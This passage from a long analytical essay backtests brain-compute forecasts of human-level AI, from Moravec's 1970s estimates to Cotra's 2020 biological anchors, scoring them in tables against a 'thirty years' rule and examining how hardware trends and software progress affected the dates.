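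The forecaster would also be unsure about hardware. A simple way to include this uncertainty is to treat the difference between the two trend fits, long-run and last ten years, as one standard deviation of extra error. The middle 80% then widens to 1994–2020, and the chance of no human-level AI by the end of 2026 rises to 2%.

The choice of buyer matters more than either. With the brain-speed anchor and equal weight on the four buyers, the chance of no human-level AI by the end of 2026 is about 16% in the 1980 run, 21% in the 1995 run and 24% in the 2010 run. A forecaster who did not know which buyer would build the machine would therefore be mildly surprised that human-level AI has not arrived.

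If the forecaster is also unsure which anchor to use, the range of forecast dates becomes very wide. For the largest machine in the 1995 run, the three anchors give 2010, 2020 and 2115. The method therefore gives a narrow range only when the forecaster has already chosen the buyer and the anchor, and the calculation provides no basis for choosing either.

Cotra's 2020 forecast was an explicitly wide distribution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives it as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Even this may have been too narrow. The site's 2026 retrospective says that the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. It quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who called the model overconfident because it used single fixed values for the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress. A forecast from 1980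 that takes its spread only from the brain estimates is overconfident for the same reason.

Another invented speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests that human-level AI is unlikely while the top supercomputer does only 10^7 operations per second, and likely to exist already once it does 10^19. Yudkowsky answers that a range this wide is more likely to contain the truth by coincidence. The range may still have failed, because the Colossus 2 data centre runs at 1.5 × 10^21 16-bit FLOP/s, 150 times the upper end.

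### Scores

The errors below are in years, with a minus sign for a forecast that is too early.

| Run | Forecast | Date | If AI arrives in 2028 | If 2035 | If 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Brain speed, largest machine | 2006 | −22 | −29 | −44 |
| 1980 | Brain speed, $1,000 | 2031 | +3 | −4 | −19 |
| 1980 | Lifetime, largest machine | 2018 | −10 | −17 | −32 |
| 1980 | "Thirty years" | 2010 | −18 | −25 | −40 |
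| 1980 | Constant chance (median) | 1998 | −30 | −37 | −52 |
| 1995 | Brain speed, largest machine | 2010 | −18 | −25 | −40 |
| 1995 | Brain speed, $1,000 | 2032 | +4 | −3 | −18 |
| 1995 | Lifetime, largest machine | 2020 | −8 | −15 | −30 |
| 1995 | "Thirty years" | 2025 | −3 | −10 | −25 |
| 1995 | Constant chance (median) | 2023 | −5 | −12 | −27 |
| 2010 | Brain speed, largest machine | 2010 | −18 | −25 | −40 |
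| 2010 | Brain speed, $1,000 | 2037 | +9 | +2 | −13 |
| 2010 | Lifetime, largest machine | 2020 | −8 | −15 | −30 |
| 2010 | "Thirty years" | 2040 | +12 | +5 | −10 |
| 2010 | Constant chance (median) | 2048 | +20 | +13 | −2 |

With the largest machine, the brain-speed anchor does worse than "thirty years" in all nine comparisons. The $1,000 version does better than "thirty years" in seven of the nine and worse in the other two, by one year and three years. The lifetime anchor with the largest machine does better in four of the nine.

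If AI arrives in 2035, the ratio of predicted wait to actual wait for brain speed on the largest machine is 0.47 for the 1980 run, 0.38 for the 1995 run and 0 for the 2010 run. For brain speed on a $1,000 machine, the ratios are 0.93, 0.93 and 1.08.

The next table shows scores for the forecast distributions, which include the spread from both the brain estimates and the hardware trend and exclude dates before the forecast was made. For the largest machine in 2010, the score is based on the lifetime anchor because the brain-speed anchor gives "now" as the forecast.

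| Forecast | Middle 80% | Not by end of 2026 | In 2028 | In 2035 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, largest machine | 1994–2020 | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 1980, $1,000 | 2009–2053 | 59% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1980, constant chance | 1983–2039 | 16% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 1995, largest machine | 2001–2025 | 7% | 1.0% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 1995, $1,000 | 2011–2056 | 64% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
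| 1995, constant chance | 1999–2088 | 47% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 2010, largest machine, lifetime | 2014–2029 | 16% | 3.0% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| 2010, $1,000 | 2027–2048 | 89% | 2.7% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| 2010, constant chance | 2016–2138 | 75% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The $1,000 forecasts score better than the constant chance in every column. The largest-machine forecasts from 1980 and 1995 score worse than it in every column, and the 2010 lifetime forecast scores better only if AI arrives in 2028.

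With a $1,000 buyer, the 1995 run makes two errors that nearly cancel. First, it assumes a $1,000 computer, but nobody expects the first human-level AI to come from training on one. Colossus 2 would cost about $39 billion at 2025 chip prices, or 39 million times as much. That is 25 doublings, so assuming a $1,000 machine makes the date about 38 years later than assuming a machine on that scale. Second, the run assumes that 10^14 operations per second are enough, which makes the date too early. Colossus 2 has more than ten million times that, and people still dispute whether human-level AI exists.

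Karnofsky would want the method scored on whether its limits have held. For the largest machine, the lifetime and evolution dates give a range of 2018 to 2138 from 1980, 2020 to 2115 from 1995, and 2020 to 2103 from 2010. All three ranges contain all three candidate dates, but they are 83 to 120 years wide, so the test was easy to pass.

The lower ends of those ranges are more impressive. The lifetime anchor correctly put human-level AI no earlier than 2018 when run from 1980, and no earlier than 2020 when run from 1995. The constant-chance rule gave a 77% chance of arrival by 2018 from 1980, and a 46% chance by 2020 from 1995. Even without the lifetime anchor and its hindsight problem, the 1980 brain-speed run correctly ruled out the 1980s and 1990s for anyone with a $10 million budget, while the constant-chance rule gave better than even odds of arrival by 2000.

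### Which inputs made the dates early or late

If 10^15 is about right, the brain estimates made the 1980 dates about 16 years too early. By 2010 the midpoint of the estimates was slightly above 10^15, so this error had disappeared.

Leaving out training also made the dates early, by 10 to 12 years in every run. The rest of the error comes from assuming that human-level AI follows once the hardware is available. For the lifetime anchor, that part is at least four years, counting from about 2022, and larger if human-level AI arrives in 2035 or 2050.

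The 1980 forecast gave dates that were too late because it assumed price-performance would keep doubling every 22 months. It went on to double every 17 months, and at that rate the largest-machine date would have been 2000 instead of 2006. A forecaster in 1995 who fitted only recent prices would have predicted dates that were too early, because the 11-month doubling time in those prices didn't last.

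Holding budgets fixed made the hardware dates too late as well. In the 1980 run, the largest machine reaches 2 × 10^12 operations per second in 2006, but Moravec reported that supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars had reached that speed by 1998. In the 1995 run, the largest machine reaches 2 × 10^16 in 2022. The top machine actually passed that speed between June 2012, when the American machine Sequoia led with 1.6 × 10^16 (R&D World), and 2015, when China's Tianhe-2 led with 3.4 × 10^16 (CIO).

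The leaky 1980 run that gave 2035 combined a 10^15 estimate of brain compute, a lifetime of training and the 22-month hardware trend. Replacing that trend with the 17-month rate that followed changes the date to 2022. If AI arrives in 2029 or later, 2022 will be further off than 2035, so the run's apparent accuracy depended on a hardware error that offset other errors.

The evolution dates are late because the anchor is large, but the exact dates depend mostly on the growth rate. From 1980, an 18-month doubling time gives 2110, the long-run fit of 22 months gives 2138, and the 29-month doubling time from the last ten years gives 2189. Multiplying the anchor by 100 delays the 2138 date by only 12 years.

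## Comparing the runs with forecasts published at the time

Published brain-compute forecasts mostly gave later dates for AI than the main runs do. Forecasters predicted when the hardware would be available, then left the arrival of AI open or put it several years or even decades later. The brain-speed run for the largest machine gives 2010 whether the forecast is made from 1995 or 2010, while most arrival dates published from the late 1980s onwards fall between 2020 and 2040. Moravec's forecasts of the 1970s are the exception, because they put the hardware in the 1980s.

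### Moravec in the 1970s

In his 1976 essay, Moravec estimated that a million LSI-11 computers would match the brain. A million dollars bought a thousand of them at the time, and he expected it to buy the equivalent of a million within ten years, or by 1986. He kept the ten-year estimate when he revised the essay in 1978, so the version published as a magazine article in 1979 implies a date of 1988.

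He gave no error bars for either date and no year for AI itself. But he was optimistic about how soon the programs would follow. He argued that AI researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems and lacked only machines fast enough to run them, and that the resulting clumsy systems would help people write better ones. In another article from the late 1970s, he conceded that people disagreed about how long the programming would take.

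Moravec recalls that his colleagues found his estimate of 10^12 operations per second "horribly pessimistic", because they hoped to build AI on computers a million times slower.

The 1980 backtest is more accurate than Moravec's forecast for the same buyer. At large-computer prices, a million dollars in 1980 bought about 10^7 instructions per second. Reaching the midpoint brain estimate from there takes 17.6 doublings, or 32 years on the 22-month trend, which gives 2012. Virginia Tech's System X provided roughly that much computing per million dollars in 2003, so the backtest is about nine years late, while Moravec's forecast was 15 to 17 years early.

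Most of the difference comes from the microprocessor price Moravec started from, which accounts for 12 years on the 22-month trend, and from the burst of progress he added to the trend.

When a backtest easily beats the forecasts of its day, hindsight may have leaked into it, and that seems to have happened here. By 1980, microprocessors were clearly going to matter, and no one had published advice to ignore them. Someone who starts a backtest from the price of large computers avoids Moravec's worst mistake partly because everybody now knows it was a mistake.

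Moravec's 2004 note on his own record also makes his forecasting look better than his printed forecasts do. In it he says that he expected a wait of about 20 years at the end of the 1970s, but the article he had published shortly before then gave ten years and a million dollars. Scoring him from the note would put the predicted date at about 2000 instead of 1988.

### What Moravec predicted in 1988

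People have given at least five different dates for the forecast in *Mind Children*. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character named after Moravec says that "strong AI" will arrive in about 2010, and that errors of a factor of ten in two of his figures would shift the date by only about seven years. Yudkowsky wrote those lines, so they aren't evidence of what Moravec thought.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion under the dialogue and quoted the passage that the 2010 date seems to come from. Moravec wrote there that if the rate of improvement held, a $10 million supercomputer would match his estimate of the brain's computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 machine would do so by 2030. Both dates are for hardware. Christiano took the surrounding text to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars.

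Other commenters pointed to the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68, which gives a date of 2028 when counted from 1988. One took this as a date for machines with human-level intelligence. Another went through the book and concluded that the phrase refers to a personal computer with the computing power of a brain, which fits the 2030 date in the passage Christiano quoted. The same reader found a claim on page 70 that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years.

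| Reader | Date | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | about 2010 | the $10 million supercomputer, with AI following at once |
| Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* | 2010–2020 | no passage cited |
| Christiano | 2010–2030 | the supercomputer and the personal computer |
| Commenters citing page 68 | 2028 | "Human equivalence in 40 years" |
| Commenter citing page 70 | by 2038 | machines surpassing people within 50 years |

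In the quoted passages, Moravec forecast that a $10 million machine would match the human brain's computing power before 2010, and that a personal computer would do so around 2028 to 2030. He didn't forecast strong AI for 2010, and he expected machines to surpass people by about 2038.

Moravec's other statements are consistent with this. He no longer expected anybody to use a supercomputer for AI, so the 2010 machine would have been used for something else. In *Superhumanism*, a profile for *Wired*, Platt (1995) reported that Moravec expected "universal" robots (able to do many kinds of work) by 2010, conscious machines by 2030 and human-level intelligence by 2040. A profile excerpted by Elon University also gives 2040, which is within two years of the date on page 70.

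Yudkowsky's reading does follow from the method. A forecaster who assumes that the software arrives with the hardware, and that someone will use the best machine available, has to predict 2010, the year the 1995 run gives for the largest machine. Moravec avoided this conclusion by assuming a poorer buyer, an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

Many recent accounts treat 2028 as Moravec's date for human-level AI. In July 2026, Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reported on a profile by Dan Kagan-Kans in *New York* magazine, for which Moravec gave his first interview in years. Asked whether the 1988 prediction still held, Moravec said that things were more or less on course and wouldn't take long. Kagan-Kans called the method crude and the brain estimate dubious, and pointed out that computing power had grown unevenly since 1988. He still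 concluded that the prediction had hit the target, which was premature with two years to go. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the profile, reports Moravec saying that sometimes you just get lucky.

### The delay Moravec added

In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Moravec predicted that the hardware needed to match the brain's general intellectual performance would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. Readers can easily mistake this for a forecast of AI. The summary on one online copy of the paper omits the word "hardware" and says that affordable machines will match the brain's intellectual capabilities by the 2020s. The essayist Gwern Branwen stressed in the discussion under Yudkowsky's dialogue that Moravec treated the hardware as a precondition, after which the research still had to be done.

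Moravec's AI forecasts from the same period imply that he expected the research to take roughly 10 to 30 years after the hardware became cheap. In *Rise of the Robots*, he said that robots with computers running 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, while Platt reported his date as 2040.

Moravec never used the backtest's best-scoring combination, a $1,000 machine and no delay. He chose the $1,000 machine but added a delay. Adding a 20-year delay to the 1995 run moves its date from 2032 to 2052. That is later than any date Moravec gave, and it would be a poor forecast if human-level AI arrives in 2028 or 2035.

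He also had to defend his choice of machine. In March 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked him whether progress in AI depended on the median researcher's computer or on the most powerful one available to any researcher. Hanson thought that if it depended on the median, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers could speed up the field. The 1995 run gives 2032 if progress depends on the median researcher's computer and 2010 if it depends on the most powerful one.

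Moravec's hardware dates moved much later as he changed his assumption about who would buy the computer. In 1974 he expected parity in 1984, and in 1988 he expected it around 2030 for a personal computer. The date moved 46 years in 14 years, more than three times as fast as a forecast that is always thirty years away. His 1999 book *Robot* gave about 2030 again. He had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but new data suggested that the cost of computing was falling faster than before. The reconstructed runs drift much less because each holds the buyer fixed.

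### Vinge, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Legg

In a 1993 talk for NASA, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the trend in hardware. He also described a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, where most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware parity with the brain was 10 to 40 years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain, and another thought they might be ten orders short.

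On the 19-month doubling trend that a forecaster could have fitted in 1995, growth of three orders of magnitude takes 16 years and growth of ten takes 53. Counting from 1992, the dates implied by the workshop's minorities were therefore 2008 and 2045, about 37 years apart. In the 1995 run, the range of published brain estimates moves each buyer's date by only 22 or 23 years, so expert opinion at the time was less settled than those estimates suggest.

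The lower end of Vinge's range has held. The upper end can't be checked yet, and some forecasters think he will be right. By mid-November 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, would start in 2027 (jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*).

Bostrom's 1998 paper was the most careful about hardware. He estimated the brain's capacity at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second and the doubling time of computing power at 12 to 18 months. He projected that the largest computer would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. It reached both figures within those periods. His AI forecast was less definite. The paper set out the case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century, but in a later postscript he gave it less than a 50%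 chance by 2033.

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, in about 2023. At the average price of AI chips sold at the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 16-bit FLOP/s, 220 times too little. Closing that gap takes nearly eight doublings, or 13 years at the 20-month doubling time that Epoch AI measured. The 2010 run with Kurzweil's brain estimate and a $1,000 machine gives 2041, which is much closer to the date that pace implies. Kurzweil's date was so early because he assumed that the growth rate would itself keep rising. Since 1999, he has kept 2029 as his date for a machine that can pass the Turing test.

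This table compares all the hardware forecasts with what happened. For the $1,000 machines, the last column uses AI chip prices unless noted.

| Forecast | Machine | Operations per second | Forecast year | Actual or projected year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1976 | $1 million | 10^12 | 1986 | about 2003 |
| Moravec 1979 | $1 million | 10^12 | 1988 | about 2003 |
| Moravec 1988 | $10 million | 10^13 | before 2010 | 2003 |
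| Moravec 1988 | $1,000 | 10^13 | by 2030 | by 2025 (2027–2030 for a complete computer doing 64-bit arithmetic) |
| Bostrom 1998 | Largest | 10^14 | 2004–2008 | by 2006 |
| Bostrom 1998 | Largest | 10^17 | 2015–2024 | by 2020 |
| Moravec 1998 | $1,000 | 10^14 | 2020s | about 2026 (2032–2037 for a complete computer doing 64-bit arithmetic) |
| Kurzweil 2001 | $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 | about 2039 |

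In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, Gwern (2026) calls the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate", and the table mostly supports this. He links the claim to the 1998 paper, which gave a computing requirement ten times higher than the 1988 book's, but that forecast has also been fairly accurate so far. Both results depend on counting the low-precision arithmetic of AI chips, which nobody was selling when Moravec wrote. The 1970s forecasts and Kurzweil's were wrong by more than a decade, in each case because the forecaster expected prices to fall faster than they had before.

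Two other forecasters predicted when AI would arrive without publishing a hardware forecast like these. One of them, Yudkowsky, guessed in 1999, at nineteen, that it would arrive in about 2020, and nobody now claims that it did.

Shane Legg's forecast did better. At the end of 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he published a probability distribution for human-level AI with a peak at 2025, a mean of 2028 and a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. He left it unchanged at the end of 2010 and again in 2011. He has since traced the 2028 date to reading Kurzweil's 1999 book, so his forecast derives from the brain-compute forecasts, though he also considered progress in neuroscience. He put a little under half of his probability on dates that have now passed without human-level AI. Even a good forecast would miss by that much about half the time.

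The date Legg forecast in 2009 is eight years later than the date from the 2010 run for the largest machine with the lifetime anchor. The run's middle 80% covers 2014 to 2029. Legg's interval is wider and would still contain an arrival in 2035. He allowed for setbacks that the run leaves out.

The next table scores the published arrival dates in the same way as the runs. A minus sign means the forecast is too early. The table omits Bostrom because he gave no central date.

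| Forecast | Arrival date | If AI arrives in 2028 | If 2035 | If 2050 | "Thirty years" from the same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988 | 2038 | +10 | +3 | −12 | 2018 |
| Vinge 1993 | 2023 | −5 | −12 | −27 | 2023 |
| Moravec 1999 | 2040 | +12 | +5 | −10 | 2029 |
| Yudkowsky 1999 | 2020 | −8 | −15 | −30 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 2029 | +1 | −6 | −21 | 2029 |
| Legg 2009 | 2028 | 0 | −7 | −22 | 2039 |

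The published forecasts do better than the "thirty years" rule in five of the 18 comparisons, worse in six and equally well in seven. Six of the ties occur because Vinge and Kurzweil both said exactly thirty years. Four of the five wins come from the two forecasts by Moravec, who had the longest delay between hardware and AI. The published forecasts beat the main runs for the largest machine, but as a group they didn't beat the rule, which takes no account of computers.

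This sample is also small, and it makes forecasters of the time look better than they were as a group. People still quote these forecasts partly because they look interesting now, and confident predictions of AI for 1995 are no longer discussed.

### Lizards, mice and monkeys

Moravec also made forecasts that could be proved wrong sooner. He thought AI had to grow from the bottom up. In a 1998 exchange about his paper, he said that early researchers such as John McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" by trying to build intelligence from the conscious surface of human thought, when most thought is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second. He said robots would have to go through stages like those in the evolution of the brain, but about ten million times faster, so ten years of robotics would cover a hundred million years of evolution.

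To fix the stages, he scaled his retina estimate to the nervous systems of various animals. A computer running 1 MIPS had the power of an insect's brain and one running 1,000 MIPS that of a guppy. He then dated four generations of robots:

- 2010: lizard level, at a few thousand MIPS
- 2020: mouse level, at about 100,000 MIPS, with the ability to learn from experience
- 2030: monkey level, at a few million MIPS, with a model of the world to plan in
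- 2040: human level, at 100 million MIPS, with the ability to reason

Hardware reached the forecast levels on time or early. A $1,000 personal computer performed about 10^10 FLOP/s in 2010, enough for a lizard brain. In 2020, $1,000 bought 10^13 FLOP/s at the price of a V100, more than enough for a monkey brain and ten years earlier than forecast.

Robots progressed more slowly than forecast. In the abstract of *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec wrote that the best computer-controlled robots resembled the simpler invertebrates, and that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make reptile-like machines possible. The computers available to individual AI programs had become 500 times as powerful by 1998, so the hardware was nearly on schedule, but by then Moravec had moved his forecast for reptile-like machines to 2010.

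Testing whether the robot Hans Moravec forecast for 2010 arrived is hard, because his animal names describe the speed of a robot's computer and not what the robot can do. In 2004 he credited the self-steering vehicles made by his company, Seegrid, with the brainpower of a guppy because they ran about a billion operations per second, although nobody had compared their abilities with a guppy's.

The best evidence about behaviour comes from Moravec's experience with his own robot vacuum cleaners. He has owned several generations of them and, according to Huxiu, says his current Roborock is the first to do what he expected of such machines in the 1980s. Finding its way around a cluttered home is roughly what he expected from a robot with a lizard's brainpower. If that counts as lizard-level behaviour, it arrived at least ten years later than he forecast, although the computing power was not late.

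Self-driving taxis support Moravec's forecast better, since driving in traffic takes more than a lizard's perception. They also carry far more computing power than he allowed for a lizard.

Moravec also got the order of the stages wrong. He put reasoning in the last generation, after perception, movement and learning. Gwern notes that language models write, code and reason well while staying physically incompetent, and that robots still work mostly in factories. Moravec's paradox, his best-known observation, should have made him doubt his order. As Infobae summarises it, abstract reasoning is fairly easy for computers, while recognising a face or picking up an object takes an enormous amount of computation. If so, there was no strong reason to expect a robotic mouse before a program that could do mathematics.

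A forecaster who used the animal stages as an early warning would therefore have been misled in 2020. No robot had a mouse's general competence, so human-level AI would have looked further behind schedule than it was. GPT-3, released that year, didn't match any of the animal stages.

Legg's intermediate milestone was more accurate. At the end of 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. Gato, a single network that DeepMind presented in 2022, could hold a simple conversation, caption images, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was more than two years late and only partly met the milestone because it couldn't hear, but companies did go on to build the kind of system Legg had described.

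### The spider objection

Yudkowsky raises a simpler difficulty. If computing power translates into ability as Moravec assumed, the supercomputers of 1988 should already have matched spiders.

Moravec's figures make the objection stronger. His retina estimate works out at ten instructions per second for each neuron. A spider has on the order of 100,000 neurons, so it would need about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), the speed of the PDP-10 on which Moravec did his early vision work. Moravec called 1 MIPS "insect brainpower". The largest scientific computers of the late 1970s ran a hundred times faster.

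The counting method in his 1976 essay gives a less extreme result. He wrote that a million neurons are associated with fast and interesting but stereotyped behaviour, as in a bee, and that a thousand are enough for a slug or a worm. He estimated a thousand bits per second for each neuron, so a bee computes 10^9 bits per second, about a hundred times his estimate for a PDP-10. By this count, the laboratory machines of the 1970s fell well short of a bee but should have been able to run the equivalent of ten slugs.

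Those machines could do little. Moravec's robot at Stanford, a camera on a cart with bicycle wheels, moved a metre at a time, and before each move it stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed what it saw. A spider can cross the same floor without stopping and catch prey on the way.

Moravec could have partly defended his comparison of the best robots of 1991 with simple invertebrates. His cart was designed to map the room from camera images, and in 1976 he had estimated that imaging vision takes a billion neurons, far more than a spider has. (Jumping spiders hunt by sight with a tiny fraction of that number, which suggests that his estimate was too high.) Robots built for simpler tasks did better. Genghis, a six-legged robot that Rodney Brooks built at MIT in 1989, walked over rough ground using small onboard processors, which is close to what Moravec meant by the comparison.

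People also had little reason to use a supercomputer to make an artificial spider in 1988, when the owners of such machines were simulating weapons and weather. The lack of an artificial spider is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of an artificial worm, which people have tried hard to make.

The remaining objection is that robots lagged behind the hardware. AI laboratories had 1 MIPS machines from about 1960, but the first robots that moved even roughly like insects came 25 to 30 years later. The lizard's computing power was cheap by 2010, and Moravec got a satisfactory vacuum cleaner in the 2020s. These gaps depend on rough judgments about what counts as matching an animal, but they are similar to the 10 to 30 years Moravec allowed between cheap hardware and human-level machines, a delay the main run leaves out.

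## Testing the assumption about software

The runs so far have held software fixed, which assumes that better programming never reduces the computation AI needs. Cotra's 2020 report assumes that software improves at a steady rate. Experiments that run old programs on new machines are evidence against both assumptions. The steady rate was also the largest error in Cotra's forecast.

### Cotra's forecast

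Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. (In his summary, Karnofsky concentrates on systems that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.) She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Astral Codex Ten lists her six anchors and the weight she gave each:

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
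|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 | 30% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra kept the last 10% of her probability for the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The neural-network figures are somewhat lower than Cotra's own medians.

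The horizon is how long a system has to act before it can tell whether it did well, which might be a second at a slot machine and ten years when starting a company. For the neural-network anchors, Cotra multiplied the FLOP the model performs in a second of thinking at human speed, the seconds in one horizon, and the number of horizons it must practise. She put the first quantity at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. Larger models need to practise more horizons, and she expected this one to have about 3 × 10^14 adjustable parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor uses the same reasoning but takes the number of parameters from the size of the human genome.

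The other inputs convert the FLOP requirement into a date. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a run of 10^33 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better software would halve the requirement every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of national GDP. With a software halving time of 2.5 years, the cost of the required run falls to the projected budget for the largest run in about 2040, at roughly $170 billion.

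Her median was later, 2052, because she gave weight to larger requirements and expected each trend to level off. For example, she capped software improvement for the evolution anchor at five orders of magnitude by 2100.

In the simplified calculation, a software halving time of two years gives 2038 and one of three years gives 2041. Software therefore appears to matter little when the forecast is tested only within Cotra's own range.

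### Running her method from earlier years

Yudkowsky's fictional OpenPhil spokesman says that Cotra's method would also have forecast about 2050 if applied in earlier years, but that isn't evidence that she ran such a test. Her estimates of the compute requirement are for 2020, so a backtest from an earlier year needs a rule for estimating the requirement at that time.

The obvious rule is to run her software trend backwards. If the requirement was 10^33 in 2020 and halves every 2.5 years, it was about 1.6 × 10^34 in 2010, 10^36 in 1995 and 6.6 × 10^37 in 1980. With the largest machine of each year, a run of 10^7 seconds, a fixed budget and the hardware trend a forecaster could have fitted at the time, the dates are:

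- 2060 from 1980
- 2052 from 1995
- 2047 from 2010

The character's arithmetic is about right, but it shows little because both the 10^33 figure and the halving rate come from 2020. A model made of steady trends also gives nearly the same date whichever point along them it starts from, so most of the agreement results from how the model is constructed.

The backwards rule also implies, oddly, that programmers using the methods of 1980 could have built transformative AI with 65,000 times as much computation as the methods of 2020 require. Yudkowsky's main challenge to the report was about a milder version of this claim.

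### GPT-2 and Go

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* derives two claims about the past from the steady halving rate. One concerns GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that uses the Transformer, a network design from 2017. If software halves the required computation about every two years, people should be able to match GPT-2 with about twice the computation, using an older kind of network and no technique invented after 2017.

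The other claim concerns AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the best human Go players in 2016. If the computing power needed halves every 2.5 to 3.3 years, it halves three or four times in ten years, so the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. Yudkowsky clearly thinks both claims are absurd. In 2006 researchers were only starting to publish a way of training networks with several layers, and they could not yet train networks with a dozen.

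Cotra's report came out before the dialogue, but her definition of the requirement provides an answer. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* describes the 2020 figure as the computation needed to develop a transformative model using 2020 architectures and algorithms. Under that definition, the amount of computation given for a particular year need not be affordable or even physically possible.

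Astral Codex Ten summarizes Cotra's argument that computation and knowledge can substitute for each other. Somebody who knew nothing about Go could still write a program that searches every possible game, though it would need vastly more computation than exists. Learning how to play well reduces the computation needed, so it counts as algorithmic progress. On this view, some amount of computation would have been enough for professional-level Go in 2006, but that amount may have been astronomically large.

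In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra also separates incremental improvement, where she expects the two-to-three-year halving time, from breakthroughs that take a task from "impossible" to "broadly feasible". AlphaGo needed deep learning, so the Go example includes a breakthrough. The factor of 8 to 16 applies only to incremental progress, so she could reject it for Go without contradicting herself.

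With this answer, the Go example no longer counts against the report, but the claim about earlier years loses its support. If a breakthrough came between 2006 and 2016, we can't find the requirement for 1995 by doubling the 2020 figure for every 2.5 years going back from 2020. The true figure might be 10^36 or 10^60. The same problem applies after 2020, since another breakthrough would make the requirement drop faster than the trend. Yudkowsky says in the dialogue that even a modest advance within deep learning would overturn the calculation if it more than halved the compute requirement in two years.

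### Old chess programs on new computers

The closest thing to a direct version of these tests comes from chess. Christiano commissioned the researcher Michael Hippke to run experiments with old and new chess programs, and summarised them in the discussion under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The benchmark was Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, and the modern program was Stockfish 8. Christiano avoided later versions of Stockfish, which contain a trained neural network, because he wanted to measure only the computation used during play.

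With modern software, a team could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computation than the winner did. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware contributed at least 64% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The 50-fold software gain over 20 years is equivalent to halving the required computation every three and a half years, slightly slower than Cotra's range.

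Measuring against the 2015 standard reverses the result. Christiano found that software then looks far more important, because the old programs practically can't be scaled up to modern strength. Fritz is stronger on a 2015 computer than it was in 1995, but adding ever more computing power doesn't make it as strong as Stockfish.

The software gain, G in the formula, therefore depends on how hard the task is. For a task that the old program could already do, G is a modest factor that grows steadily. For a task that the old program couldn't do, G can be enormous, and it appears only when somebody writes the new program. No program from 1980 or 1995 could achieve human-level AI, so the 50-fold figure doesn't apply to it, although the gain on tasks the old program could do is easier to measure.

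The alignment researcher Mark Xu offered a model that fits these results. In his model, each algorithm has a range of computing power over which more computation improves it, and returns fall steeply beyond that range. He suggested that a new algorithm is only somewhat more efficient than an old one within the old one's range, and that its main benefit is a longer range. To support this, he cited measurements comparing Transformers with the LSTM, an older design for processing text.

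Xu was replying to the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who had asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computation would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3, or let classical game-tree search match AlphaGo. In Xu's model, the answer can be no and computation can still drive progress, provided somebody invents an algorithm with a longer range soon after there is enough computation to use it. Kosoy found one part of this suspicious, because she saw no reason why the relation between computation and performance should stay smooth between very different kinds of algorithm.

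A brain-compute forecast depends on that assumption about software. The assumption held for decades in chess, where many people worked on a well-defined game, but it failed for long stretches in AI more broadly, as the Netflix Prize entry of 2007 shows.

### Measurements of software progress

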